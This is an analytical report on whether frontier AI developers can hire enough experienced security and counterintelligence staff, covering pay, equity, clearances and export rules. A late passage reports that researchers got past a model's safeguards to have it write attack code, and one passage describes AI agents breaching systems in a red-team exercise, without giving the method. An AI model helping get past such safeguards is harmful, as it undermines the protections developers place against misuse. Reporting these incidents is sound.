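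Much of what governments know about foreign hackers is classified. Security companies publish reports, but often after the attackers have changed their methods. People who leave an agency can't share classified details with a new employer, but they can bring judgement, such as a sense of what a state operation looks like in its first days and which odd events deserve a week of investigation.

That judgement comes from handling cases, and there have been few. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about Google's AI infrastructure. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments created in early 2023 to fight technology theft, had charged 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The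 Trump administration later disbanded it, according to IANS, which leaves one fewer place to learn the work.

Cases can also stay ambiguous for months. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, and he has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government and say they are still investigating what he intended to do with hundreds of audio files found on his computer. A company investigator has to decide what to do about a colleague based on similar evidence, without a prosecutor's legal powers.

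The job adverts reflect how long this takes. OpenAI asks for eight or more years in counterintelligence, insider risk, supply chain security or one of several related fields for an investigator who will protect secret manufacturing programmes. According to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, Anthropic wants a threat intelligence engineer, who must have at least five years' experience and deep knowledge of a particular state hacking group or advanced criminal group. Someone who has spent years tracking a ransomware gang could apply, so more people qualify for this post than for the ten places RAND had in mind.

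### Who runs security at the developers

The careers of the security chiefs at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that people can gain experience defending against states outside intelligence and law enforcement. Huxiu goes too far in arguing that those are basically the only places to get it.

Anthropic's first security chief, Jason Clinton, arrived in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google. According to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*, he had most recently led infrastructure security for the Chrome browser, working on defence against "advanced persistent threats", the industry's term for patient, well-funded attackers that often work for states. Hill reports in *Anthropic Expands Security Team With CISO Hire From Netflix* that Clinton is now deputy to Vitaly Gudanets, who had been Netflix's security chief for nearly four years and had also spent over a decade at Google. Flynn,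 who founded the group that caught Aurora, has run security at Google DeepMind since May 2024. Between those two jobs he held senior security posts at Facebook, Uber and Amazon, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*.

The other two chiefs have links to defence contracting and incident response. Dane Stuckey came to OpenAI from Palantir, a data analytics company that does a lot of work for defence and intelligence agencies. He had held senior security roles there for more than ten years, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Vijay Bolina, DeepMind's chief information security officer from December 2019 to August 2025, had earlier worked at the incident response firm Mandiant and at Booz Allen Hamilton, a large defence contractor, according to *Vijay B*, an entry in The Org's directory of company staff.

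None of the five came straight from a government agency, and three had spent years at Google. Working at Google does not prove that someone has fought a state attacker, but Flynn and Clinton did so there, according to their biographies.

Former agency staff are easier to find in corporate security, which covers offices, travel, investigations and the people who work for the company. Aristedes Mahairas became OpenAI's global head of corporate security in August 2025 after nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). He joined the bureau in 1996 and took charge of its Special Operations/Cyber Division in New York in 2015, according to *Aristedes Mahairas*, a biography from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers. The dates imply that he left the FBI around 2020, about five years before he joined OpenAI.

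Another FBI veteran took even longer to reach a frontier AI developer. The Org's *Patrick G* describes a former supervisory special agent who left the FBI for LinkedIn in 2011, moved to Lending Club and then Twitter, and joined OpenAI as vice-president of corporate security in 2023.

OpenAI also hired Dave Aitel in 2024. According to Lawfare, he is a former NSA computer scientist and veteran offensive-security researcher who founded the security firm Immunity. He has the kind of background RAND wanted on an SL4 team, though he may work on OpenAI's products and research rather than its own defence.

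Little has been published about people below this level. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that former US intelligence staff work on insider risk at Anthropic. The report doesn't name these people, and former intelligence officers often have little public history. The analysts and engineers who would fill most of RAND's ten places may therefore be the hardest for outsiders to count.

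### Board members and advisers

The most famous former officials connected with AI developers do not work on their security day to day. General Paul Nakasone, who directed the NSA and commanded the US military's Cyber Command until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. He also joined its safety and security committee, which advises the full board on critical decisions (Fortune, 2024). Nakasone can ask the security chief better questions than most directors, and may know whom to hire. But he isn't on the security staff and wouldn't be expected to investigate suspicious servers himself.

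Anthropic's national security advisory council is even further removed. It began in August 2025 with eleven members, including David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. Luber has the most relevant career of the eleven, having spent 38 years in government focused on cyber operations, state attackers and security partnerships with companies. The other members include two former senators and two former heads of the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons.

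According to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, Anthropic's council of advisors helps the company find national security uses for its technology, deepen its partnerships with government and support industry standards. The article does not list protecting Anthropic's own model weights among the council's tasks.

AI companies also have a commercial reason to recruit such people. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) reports that they are poaching former agency leaders who can secure public contracts and reassure the administration. Any particular appointment could have a security motive, a commercial one, or both. The appointments of Cohen and Luber are poor evidence of whether Anthropic can find enough full-time defenders.

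### How many people are there?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people have hands-on experience defending against state attackers. Labour statistics classify workers by occupation, not by the kind of attacker they defend against, and intelligence agencies have good reasons not to disclose the size of their teams. Surveys of the wider profession don't help much either, because most people who work in threat intelligence track criminals at least some of the time.

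Two invented pool sizes show how much the missing number matters. Five developers at SL4 would need at least 50 such people between them. If 1,000 people in the world qualified and could take the job, the developers would have to hire one in 20 of them. That would be very hard, since many of them like their present work, live in the wrong country or have the wrong speciality. If there were 10,000, the developers would need only one in 200, which ought to be possible for rich companies.

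Other companies want the same people. Ma (2026) reports in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* that Nvidia hired 16 counterintelligence staff in 2026, and that ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, is looking for an intelligence officer based in Taiwan.

The pool can also grow without anyone leaving an agency, because defenders learn from being attacked. Foreign spies are targeting the leading AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to IANS. This year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave staff advice that ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. An engineer who joined one of these companies' security teams in 2023 might now have three years of experience that hardly any employer could have offered a decade ago. But if the companies hire these engineers from one another, that doesn't solve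 the shortage for the developers as a group.

### Did departures from government enlarge the supply?

Cuts to the US federal workforce put many more former officials on the job market. More than 200,000 federal workers had left by early 2026, with the largest share of the reductions at the Pentagon, according to Partnership for Public Service figures cited by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. The total covers every agency and occupation, so it doesn't show how many had worked against foreign hackers or spies.

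ClearanceJobs infers that tens of thousands of people with deep expertise in intelligence, defence acquisition, cyber operations and emerging technology are looking for work. That may be right, but the site's business depends on such people, and the description also covers procurement officials who have never handled an intrusion.

The departures almost certainly increased the number of experienced people private companies can hire, but only by reducing the number in government. It is much less clear how many more are available to AI developers. The two FBI veterans at OpenAI spent about five and twelve years elsewhere before joining. If those who left in 2025 follow similar paths, many will work for technology companies or consultancies first and reach an AI developer around 2030 or later. OpenAI's hires from the CIA may have taken a shorter route.

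In the long run, the cuts could reduce the supply. A smaller agency presumably trains fewer of the beginners whom companies would want to hire in the late 2030s.

Foreign intelligence services are recruiting from the same group. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found more than 100 websites that analysts tie to a network, probably linked to China, that targets former US officials. Several of the sites sought candidates with government experience or the ability to get a clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that in 2025 the Justice Department announced at least five cases against current or former government personnel accused of passing sensitive information to foreign services, and that in nearly all of them the first contact was online. A developer that interviews a recently dismissed analyst therefore has to ask whether a foreign service has also contacted her. The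 analyst has been warned repeatedly about flattering messages from recruiters on LinkedIn and may ignore a genuine one.

As of November 2025, the government also lacked enough AI security specialists to respond to a national security crisis involving AI, such as the theft of a leading model's weights. Most of the expertise was in companies, universities and non-profits. The government's own teams, such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national laboratories, were small and overstretched. Even its faster hiring procedures routinely took three to six months, and keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at private-sector salaries would have been too expensive.

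"AI security" in this sense includes people who test models and study how they misbehave, so the agencies' shortage differs from the one AI developers face. The agencies have many people who understand foreign spies but few who understand how a frontier model is trained and served, while developers have roughly the opposite problem. People who know both are rare in either place, and each side has a reason to keep them.

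Developers probably can't count on US agencies to fill the gap. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

### What Falkenberg said about scarcity

Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent and president of Insite Risk Management, has made the most direct public statement that these people are scarce. He told Reuters in November 2026, in remarks that Ma reproduces, that "the AI firms have snapped up a lot of security talent" and that "demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience."

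Some retellings kept only the second half of Falkenberg's remarks and exaggerated it. Huxiu reported him as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic still could not find people despite the salaries they offered, but he did not say this in the remarks that Ma quotes. His first sentence suggests the opposite, as do the Reuters figures in the same article, which show that counterintelligence hiring at both companies more than doubled in a year.

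The two halves of what he said are compatible. If few people have the right experience and AI developers are the most attractive employers, the developers can fill many of their posts, and the shortage would be worst at contractors, agencies and less wealthy companies. Developers would still face long searches, expensive offers and second-choice hires.

Falkenberg's remark is an informed opinion. He gave no figures and didn't say at what level of pay demand exceeds supply. He works in the security business, so he is well placed to notice a shortage, but he also stands to gain if companies believe there is one.

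Employers' requirements are another rough test of scarcity, since a company that can't find candidates would normally ask for less. OpenAI seems to have asked for more. In early 2024 it advertised for an insider risk investigator with at least three years' experience, according to Huxiu. Its 2026 advert for a senior global security investigator asks for eight years and a US security clearance. The comparison is weak because these are different jobs and the work may have become harder, but a company that was failing to hire anyone would be unlikely to add a clearance requirement.

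Job openings are even weaker evidence of scarcity. The Stack reported that when Gudanets was appointed, Anthropic was "hiring widely across security", with vacancies in incident response and cloud security. Some of those jobs could go to engineers laid off by cloud companies, including people who have never faced a state attacker.

The claim that candidates are scarce is least convincing for security chiefs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all filled that post with people who had long careers at large companies, and Anthropic has also kept its previous chief. A shortage is more plausible among the specialists below them, such as counterintelligence investigators who can follow a machine learning researcher's work, or engineers who have both attacked and defended the systems a state would target. The companies could settle the question by publishing how long these specialist jobs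 stay open and how many candidates turn down offers.

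## Can AI developers outbid big technology companies and finance?

Most specialists who have faced state attackers already have good jobs, so an AI developer has to give them a reason to move, and the simplest is higher pay. In November 2026 Ma reported that most counterintelligence salaries at firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were between $200,000 and $500,000, according to Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. Even the bottom of that range is about one and a half times the median for US information security analysts. But the people AI developers most want already earn far more than the median, and their current employers can raise their pay too.

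### Salaries in the job adverts

Several US states, including California and New York, require employers to put a pay range in job adverts. The range normally covers base salary but not bonuses or equity (shares, or rights to shares, in the company). OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (National Security)* (2026) promises "generous equity" on top of the salary, plus performance bonuses for eligible staff. Anthropic offers equity and possibly incentive pay, but neither company gives amounts.

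Press reports about spy-catching jobs have focused on three adverts: OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026), Anthropic's *Security Engineer* (2026), which is a threat intelligence post, and Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator*. The table lists them with similar jobs at the same companies.

| Employer and job | Experience wanted | Base salary | Date of advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator | 8 years or more | $230,400–$500,000 | February 2026 |
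| OpenAI, global detection and response lead | 10 years or more | $347,000–$490,000 | Undated |
| OpenAI, investigator for secret manufacturing programmes | 8 years or more | $288,000–$425,000 | Undated |
| Anthropic, threat intelligence engineer | 5 years or more | $320,000–$405,000 | May 2026 |
| Anthropic, insider risk investigator | 5 to 8 years | $245,000–$305,000 | Undated |

The range for OpenAI's senior investigator looks wider than it is. OpenAI labelled it "multiple ranges", and a listing of OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* for San Francisco alone gave $383,000 to $500,000. The lower figure probably applies to another city or a lower grade. (OpenAI also accepts people who are willing and eligible to get a security clearance, so the post is open to more candidates than Huxiu's summary suggested.)

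In San Francisco, OpenAI's minimum salary for this investigator is $78,000 above Anthropic's maximum for an insider risk investigator. Both jobs involve interviewing people and searching logs, though OpenAI also wants someone who can examine hardware and suppliers. A person qualified for both would need a lot of equity, or a strong preference for Anthropic, to take the lower salary. AI developers therefore compete with one another as well as with other industries, and some offer less. The job board that carried the OpenAI advert also listed a detection and response engineer job at xAI for $200,000 to $340,000, compared with $300,000 to $405,000 for similar work at Anthropic.

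These salaries are high for security engineers. Fast AI Jobs, the job board that carried Anthropic's *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2026), calculated a median salary of $210,000 from 112 security engineering adverts. The highest salary in its sample was $405,000, which is also the top of Anthropic's range for several security jobs. The developers pay less for some other security jobs, such as OpenAI's personnel security specialist, which pays $126,000 to $175,000.

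### Has pay gone up?

In early 2024, OpenAI sought an insider risk investigator at a salary of $140,000 to $275,000, according to Huxiu. The range for the 2026 investigator job is 65% higher at the bottom and 82% higher at the top. But OpenAI wants five more years of experience for the newer job, so the increase doesn't show that it now pays more for the same experience.

Comparing pay for the same job at two dates is fairer. Anthropic advertised a senior software security engineer job at $320,000 to $405,000 in January 2026, and a copy of the advert on the website of Index Ventures, a venture capital firm, had the same range in September. But pay for one threat intelligence job seems to have risen. Anthropic advertised it at $300,000 to $320,000, and Fast AI Jobs has what looks like a later copy at $320,000 to $405,000.

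One flat salary and one apparent rise are weak evidence for or against a shortage in the economists' sense. A bidding war also wouldn't appear in job adverts if companies offered more shares without changing their salary ranges.

### What rival employers can offer

Government is the easiest employer to outbid. The main US federal pay scale topped out at $195,200 in 2025, below the bottom of Revelio's range. Agencies also cannot offer shares. An FBI investigator at that ceiling would almost double her salary by taking the OpenAI post in San Francisco. But she would give up a federal pension and powers that no company has, such as the power to apply for a search warrant.

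Large technology companies are harder to outbid because they pay senior engineers a yearly bonus and regular grants of listed shares on top of salary. At principal level, the shares can be worth more than the salary. An engineer with a $300,000 salary may take a cut in total pay if she moves to an AI developer for a salary of $405,000.

Banks and trading firms usually pay a yearly bonus, and trading firms pay much of it in cash. A trading firm's bonus can be very large in a good year and small in a bad one, but the recipient doesn't have to guess what a share will be worth in four years. These firms also need to protect their trading programs, since a rival could profit from a stolen one. Their job adverts leave out the bonus and AI developers' adverts leave out the equity, so published salaries don't show which pays a senior security engineer more.

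Security start-ups generally offer lower salaries but a larger share of the company. Most of those shares end up worth little, but a start-up can also offer a principal engineer the chance to be a founder or to run the whole technical side, which an AI developer with thousands of employees can't match at any salary.

### What the equity is worth

Anthropic's accounts show that much of its pay lies outside the advertised salaries. The company spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts this at $106,920 per employee per month, or about $1.28 million a year. That is more than three times the highest salary in Anthropic's security adverts, and equity presumably makes up most of the difference. The average includes executives and star researchers, so a typical security engineer may get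 much less.

When someone joined matters even more than their job. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion stock options when the company prepared to list its shares, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. These options gave staff the right to buy shares at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91, so each option was worth about $80 when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, put the average employee's wealth above $40 million, with at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more.

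A security engineer hired now can't repeat that, because the company will base her grant on roughly today's share price. Even people who joined a few months before the listing may have gained little by the time of the sale. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). At $83 a share, its 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and some of that increase was cash raised in the listing.

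Before Anthropic's listing, staff could not freely sell their shares. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, relayed Anthropic's warning against any sale without the company's approval. The listing lifted this restriction in stages. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), directors, officers and current and former employees other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Further batches of 303 million to 353 million shares, including other holders' stock, become available for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. Later batches follow the company's earnings reports over the next year.

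New hires also earn their shares in instalments, commonly over four years, a process called vesting. Someone who leaves after 18 months keeps the shares that have vested and loses the rest. An engineer who changes jobs therefore usually gives up unvested shares at her current employer, and the new employer has to make up for them before its offer amounts to a raise.

Anthropic's share price has been volatile. It opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that it had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November. Fortune put it at about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, or roughly $120. Staff at other newly listed AI companies have fared worse. Pau's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic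 Employees* reports that shares in Cerebras, which makes AI chips, fell sharply in the six months after its listing, and that employees who kept their shares lost money they could have made by selling earlier.

OpenAI was still private when Anthropic went public. A candidate comparing the two has to discount OpenAI's equity because she might not be able to sell it when she wants to, although she may also hope for the kind of gain that Anthropic's early staff made.

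### One engineer, two employers

An invented example shows how much depends on the share price. A principal engineer at a large technology company earns $800,000 a year: $300,000 in salary, a $60,000 bonus and $440,000 in listed shares. Anthropic offers her $405,000 in salary, no bonus, and shares worth $2.4 million that vest evenly over four years. If the share price never changed, the shares would add $600,000 a year, and she would earn just over $1 million a year, about $205,000 more than she does now, before tax.

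Anthropic sets the number of shares when it makes the grant. A $2.4 million grant is about 28,900 shares (7,230 a year) at $83 a share, or 20,000 shares (5,000 a year) at $120. The table shows her yearly pay at Anthropic for different share prices at vesting.

| Price when the shares vest | Yearly pay if granted at $83 | Yearly pay if granted at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | $705,000 | $613,000 |
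| $83 | $1,005,000 | $820,000 |
| $120 | $1,273,000 | $1,005,000 |

To match her current $800,000, she needs $395,000 a year from the shares. If the grant was made when the share price was $83, she gets that amount as long as the price stays above about $55. If it was made at $120, the price has to stay above about $79, and on 24 November it was about $3 above that. Two engineers with identical offers could therefore face very different risks if they were hired two weeks apart.

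Her present employer's shares can also fall, and a slump in AI would probably hurt both companies, which narrows the difference in risk between moving and staying. A trading firm offering her $800,000, mostly in cash, would protect her better against such a slump, and a cautious person with a mortgage might reasonably choose that offer over an expected $1 million.

The outcome also depends on how large a grant she can negotiate. If Anthropic offered $1.2 million in shares over four years, she would earn $705,000 a year if the share price stayed constant, and would lose money by moving. Anthropic could win her back by doubling the grant. This would cost another $300,000 a year, which is trivial for the company if it needs only a few such people.

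### Competition from inside the developers

Some security experts join an AI developer but not its security team. OpenAI hired Michael Aiello and Clint Gibler, and Anthropic hired Sam Blackshear, for product or research work. This work can improve security for millions of customers or teach a model to find software flaws. Protecting the employer's own servers may look narrow by comparison, and people outside the company don't hear about it when it goes well.

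The salaries give people little reason to choose defence over investigating misuse. OpenAI's abuse investigator, who looks into misuse of its models, earns $230,400 to $425,000 and can work remotely in the United States or from London. Its senior global security investigator earns $230,400 to $500,000 but must work on site in San Francisco, Seattle, New York or Washington. An investigator living in Denver would have to move for a job that might not pay more.

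AI researchers are paid much more. Competition for them has pushed yearly packages of salary, stock and benefits above $1 million, according to Kabir. He also mentions a researcher whom Meta reportedly recruited with a package worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. Security engineers skilled in machine learning can apply for research jobs, so security teams have to compete with research pay for people who understand both fields.

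The pay gap between security staff and researchers may affect security chiefs less. Huxiu puts the yearly pay of top corporate security chiefs at $1 million to $4 million including stock, though without a clear source. That is about as much as many well-paid researchers earn. The principal engineers and investigators below them are more likely to notice that they earn less than the people they protect.

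### Reasons other than pay

People rarely explain in public why they turned down a security job, so the evidence on other motives comes mostly from recruiters, job adverts and events at the companies. Authority seems to matter to candidates. A recruiter of security staff told Huxiu that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like. An experienced candidate will probably ask whether the employer gives its security team the veto that RAND wanted at SL4, since she'll be blamed for a theft even if the company ignored her advice.

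OpenAI's history could worry such a candidate. A hacker got into its internal discussion forum in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. The company told staff that April but didn't tell the public or the police, on the grounds that no customer data was taken and executives saw no link to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager there, then warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign theft. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for leaking information, and he called the dismissal political. Since then OpenAI has hired Stuckey and Mahairas to run its security, so a candidate might equally conclude that the company has changed.

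Investigators must also be comfortable with the work. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a leak inquiry in which its security team reportedly searched their personal phones, according to Huxiu. The three deny leaking and say the company is destroying a culture of openness. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. A former counterintelligence officer may consider such an inquiry routine, but an engineer who admires the researchers may not want to join the team that ran it.

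A developer's mission can attract candidates. In its *Security Engineer* application form, Anthropic asks candidates why they want to work there and says it values the answer highly. It also wants its insider risk investigator to understand what is at stake in AI safety. Candidates who share that concern may accept a lower salary, which could partly explain how Anthropic recruits investigators for less than OpenAI offers. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous for anyone to build may refuse these jobs at any salary, and so may people who find the talk of a mission off-putting.

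Location and working conditions favour different employers. Anthropic expects most staff in the office at least a quarter of the time, and describes the threat intelligence job as remote-friendly with required travel. That suits former officials who want to stay near Washington. Constantin reports that OpenAI divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. Former agency staff are used to such rules, but engineers from ordinary technology companies may dislike them. Anthropic also warns in its stock market filing that states and competitors could put pressure on its employees, which would affect their families too.

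Workload is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI wants its senior investigator to run cases lasting several months, and Anthropic wants its insider risk investigator to respond quickly to urgent requests. Some of the work is also discouraging. Cathedral, a security company that took part in Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, used AI agents to break into outside software that Anthropic relies on. In less than 12 hours, the agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offers and internal messages about the most advanced models, according to Huxiu. Anthropic says the test affected a limited set of systems and no model weights or code. Many good security engineers would enjoy fixing such a problem if the company let them.

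### Is money what holds hiring back?

Anthropic, at least, could afford to pay senior security staff more. If it employed 100 of them and raised each one's yearly package by $1 million, the extra $100 million would be about 1.5% of its annual staff spending at the third-quarter rate, and 0.3% of its $33.24 billion revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104.04 billion for those nine months, but it kept spending heavily on people and computing. A company that can afford such raises but still leaves these posts empty has either decided that they aren't worth the money or can't find the right people at any pay it has offered.

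The best argument that money does matter is that higher offers to recruits can seem unfair to existing staff. A company might have 90 security staff on $1 million each and want to hire ten outsiders who will come only for $1.3 million. If it pays the newcomers more and the existing staff find out, it will probably have to raise everyone's pay to match. The raises would cost $27 million and the recruits' pay $13 million, or $4 million per new hire. Managers who look at one vacancy at a time may refuse to pay this, even though the company could afford it. Raising security pay could also lead engineers in other departments to ask for more.

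High pay can also make staff harder to keep. Cameron cites estimates that perhaps half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million, and Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raises the possibility that they will leave. Security staff who joined early enough to be that rich no longer need a salary of $400,000. A larger equity grant would do little to keep them, but the company might retain them by giving them more authority or more interesting work.

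Pay seems to be an obstacle mainly in hiring principal engineers from large technology companies and trading firms, whose bonuses and unvested shares make them expensive to move. A developer can overcome this if it is willing to exceed its own pay bands. Pay is unlikely to stop former government investigators, because developers already offer far more than the agencies did. Their experience, eligibility and willingness to do the job matter more, and a better offer can't change the first two.

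## How do clearances, nationality rules and vetting narrow the field?

Some people with the right experience can't take a senior security job at an AI developer, whatever the offer. A few of these jobs require a US security clearance, which the government gives only to citizens. Others may involve technology that the employer can't show to a foreign national without a licence. The developer also has to decide whether to trust the candidate, and it has weaker tools for this than an intelligence agency.

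### How a US clearance works

A clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. People can't apply for one themselves, even at their own expense, because the government investigates only those who need classified information for a particular job. The employer must request it, and a private employer first needs a facility clearance, which is the government's approval for the company to do classified work.

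A company can't start that process alone either. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, must sponsor it for a contract that requires access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then examines who owns and influences the company, and may limit the role of foreign investors. The company's most senior manager and the officials in charge of security and the insider threat programme all need personal clearances.

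The company can then put forward for clearance employees who need access for the contract and recruits who have accepted a written job offer. It may not seek clearances for extra people to keep in reserve. An AI developer that wants ten cleared investigators ready before a foreign service attacks can get clearances only for as many as its classified work requires.

Each candidate fills in the SF-86 questionnaire, and investigators check records and interview people who know them. Officials then weigh 13 kinds of concern, including foreign influence, debt and drug use. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months, but in 2024 and early 2025 even the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average. DCSA has since worked on its backlog, so newer cases may be quicker, and it sometimes grants interim access before a case is finished.

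People lose access to classified information when they leave the job that required it. If another sponsor takes them on within 24 months, the government can normally restore their eligibility without a full new investigation. Many officials who left federal agencies in 2025 are close to that limit. Someone who left in March 2025 and hasn't held a cleared job since has until about March 2027. The two FBI veterans who spent five and twelve years elsewhere before joining OpenAI would have passed the limit, unless an employer in between kept their clearances active.

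### Why an AI developer asks for a clearance

Model weights and training methods are mostly trade secrets, not classified information, so guarding them doesn't require a clearance. But OpenAI wants its senior global security investigator to have a clearance or be willing and eligible to get one, probably because the government classifies much of what it knows about foreign spies. If an agency suspects one of the company's employees or sees a foreign service preparing an attack, it may be able to share its evidence only with someone who has a clearance.

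Even then, the investigator can't pass the details to an uncleared engineer who needs to know which server to check. Agencies sometimes write an unclassified version of a warning, but it may leave out the most useful part. A developer therefore benefits from a few cleared people in different parts of the security team. It doesn't need the whole team cleared, and the rule against reserves would probably prevent that.

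Developers also need cleared staff to install and support models on classified government networks. Anthropic was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Classified work can justify a facility clearance, but the clearance then depends on the company's relations with its customer. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop restrictions on some military uses. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A company that loses its classified contracts eventually loses the reason for its facility clearance, so a dispute over product policy could end its security team's access to classified warnings.

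A few people can get a clearance without a classified contract. The Department of Homeland Security has sponsored individuals at companies that run critical infrastructure, though the government still chooses whom to sponsor.

### Clearances in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. In Britain, too, a person needs a sponsor for clearance, and a central service, UK Security Vetting, carries out the checks. The main levels are Security Check (SC), for regular access to secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), for top secret material. DV includes a long interview about the candidate's finances, relationships and private life. The service aims to finish SC in 25 days and DV in 95, though it missed these targets by a wide margin in 2022.

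Britain grants clearances to foreign nationals, although some posts are open only to British citizens. It normally looks for about five years' residence for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for Developed Vetting (DV), since investigators can't easily check time spent abroad. A German engineer who has lived in London for six years could therefore qualify for SC, but if she lived in San Francisco, she couldn't get a US clearance until she became a US citizen.

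### Who counts as foreign?

US export law can restrict access even to unclassified material. Under the deemed-export rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Under a similar rule, showing American technology in London to an employee from a third country can count as sending it to that employee's country.

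Defence contractors and chip makers have followed the rule for decades. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes their use of technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how the company will enforce this. If a job needs controlled technology, the employer applies for a licence for that person, attaches a résumé, and keeps them away from the technology while the government decides. Exceptions let employers share some technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The government's policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals.

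The government currently enforces no general export control on model weights. The Trump administration chose not to enforce a January 2025 rule that would have introduced one, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Export controls can still cover a model's output. Just Security points out that testing whether an unreleased model can help with weapons or hacking might release controlled information to the tester. Just Security also wants developers to log all inputs and outputs of their internal models. Security staff who read those logs could then see controlled information too.

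An employer can't avoid these complications by hiring only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers from rejecting people in certain protected groups, including refugees, because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A developer with a classified contract may require citizenship for the jobs that the contract covers, but it may not reject people in those groups just because it feels safer hiring citizens.

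| Person's status | Can hold a US clearance? | Does the deemed-export rule apply? | Protected from rejection over citizenship status? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent resident (green card holder) | No | No | Usually, but the protection can lapse if she doesn't apply for citizenship in time |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | No | No | Yes |
| Worker on a temporary visa, such as an H-1B | No | Yes | No |

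The table shows why being foreign-born is a poor guide to who can do a job. An engineer born in Shanghai who became a US citizen can apply for a clearance and needs no export licence, but a British colleague on a temporary visa can't get a clearance and might need a licence. Civil rights law also gives the visa holder some protection by forbidding employers to reject people for their national origin.

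In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had wrongly cited export rules as a reason to turn away refugees and people with asylum. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court ruled on how cautious employers may be when applying those rules.

### The summer 2026 controls on Anthropic

The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in summer 2026 covered only two models and lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and couldn't check users' nationality in real time,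 so it cut off every customer.

The order arose because researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws and write demonstration attacks, not because of any suspicion about Anthropic's employees. Anthropic found that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

Foreign employees kept their jobs but lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department exempted them from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Foreign specialists presumably couldn't test the filter on Fable 5 until the controls ended, even if they were the best people for the job. The order applied to "foreign nationals",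 but it may not have affected green card holders, because export rules don't normally treat them as foreign.

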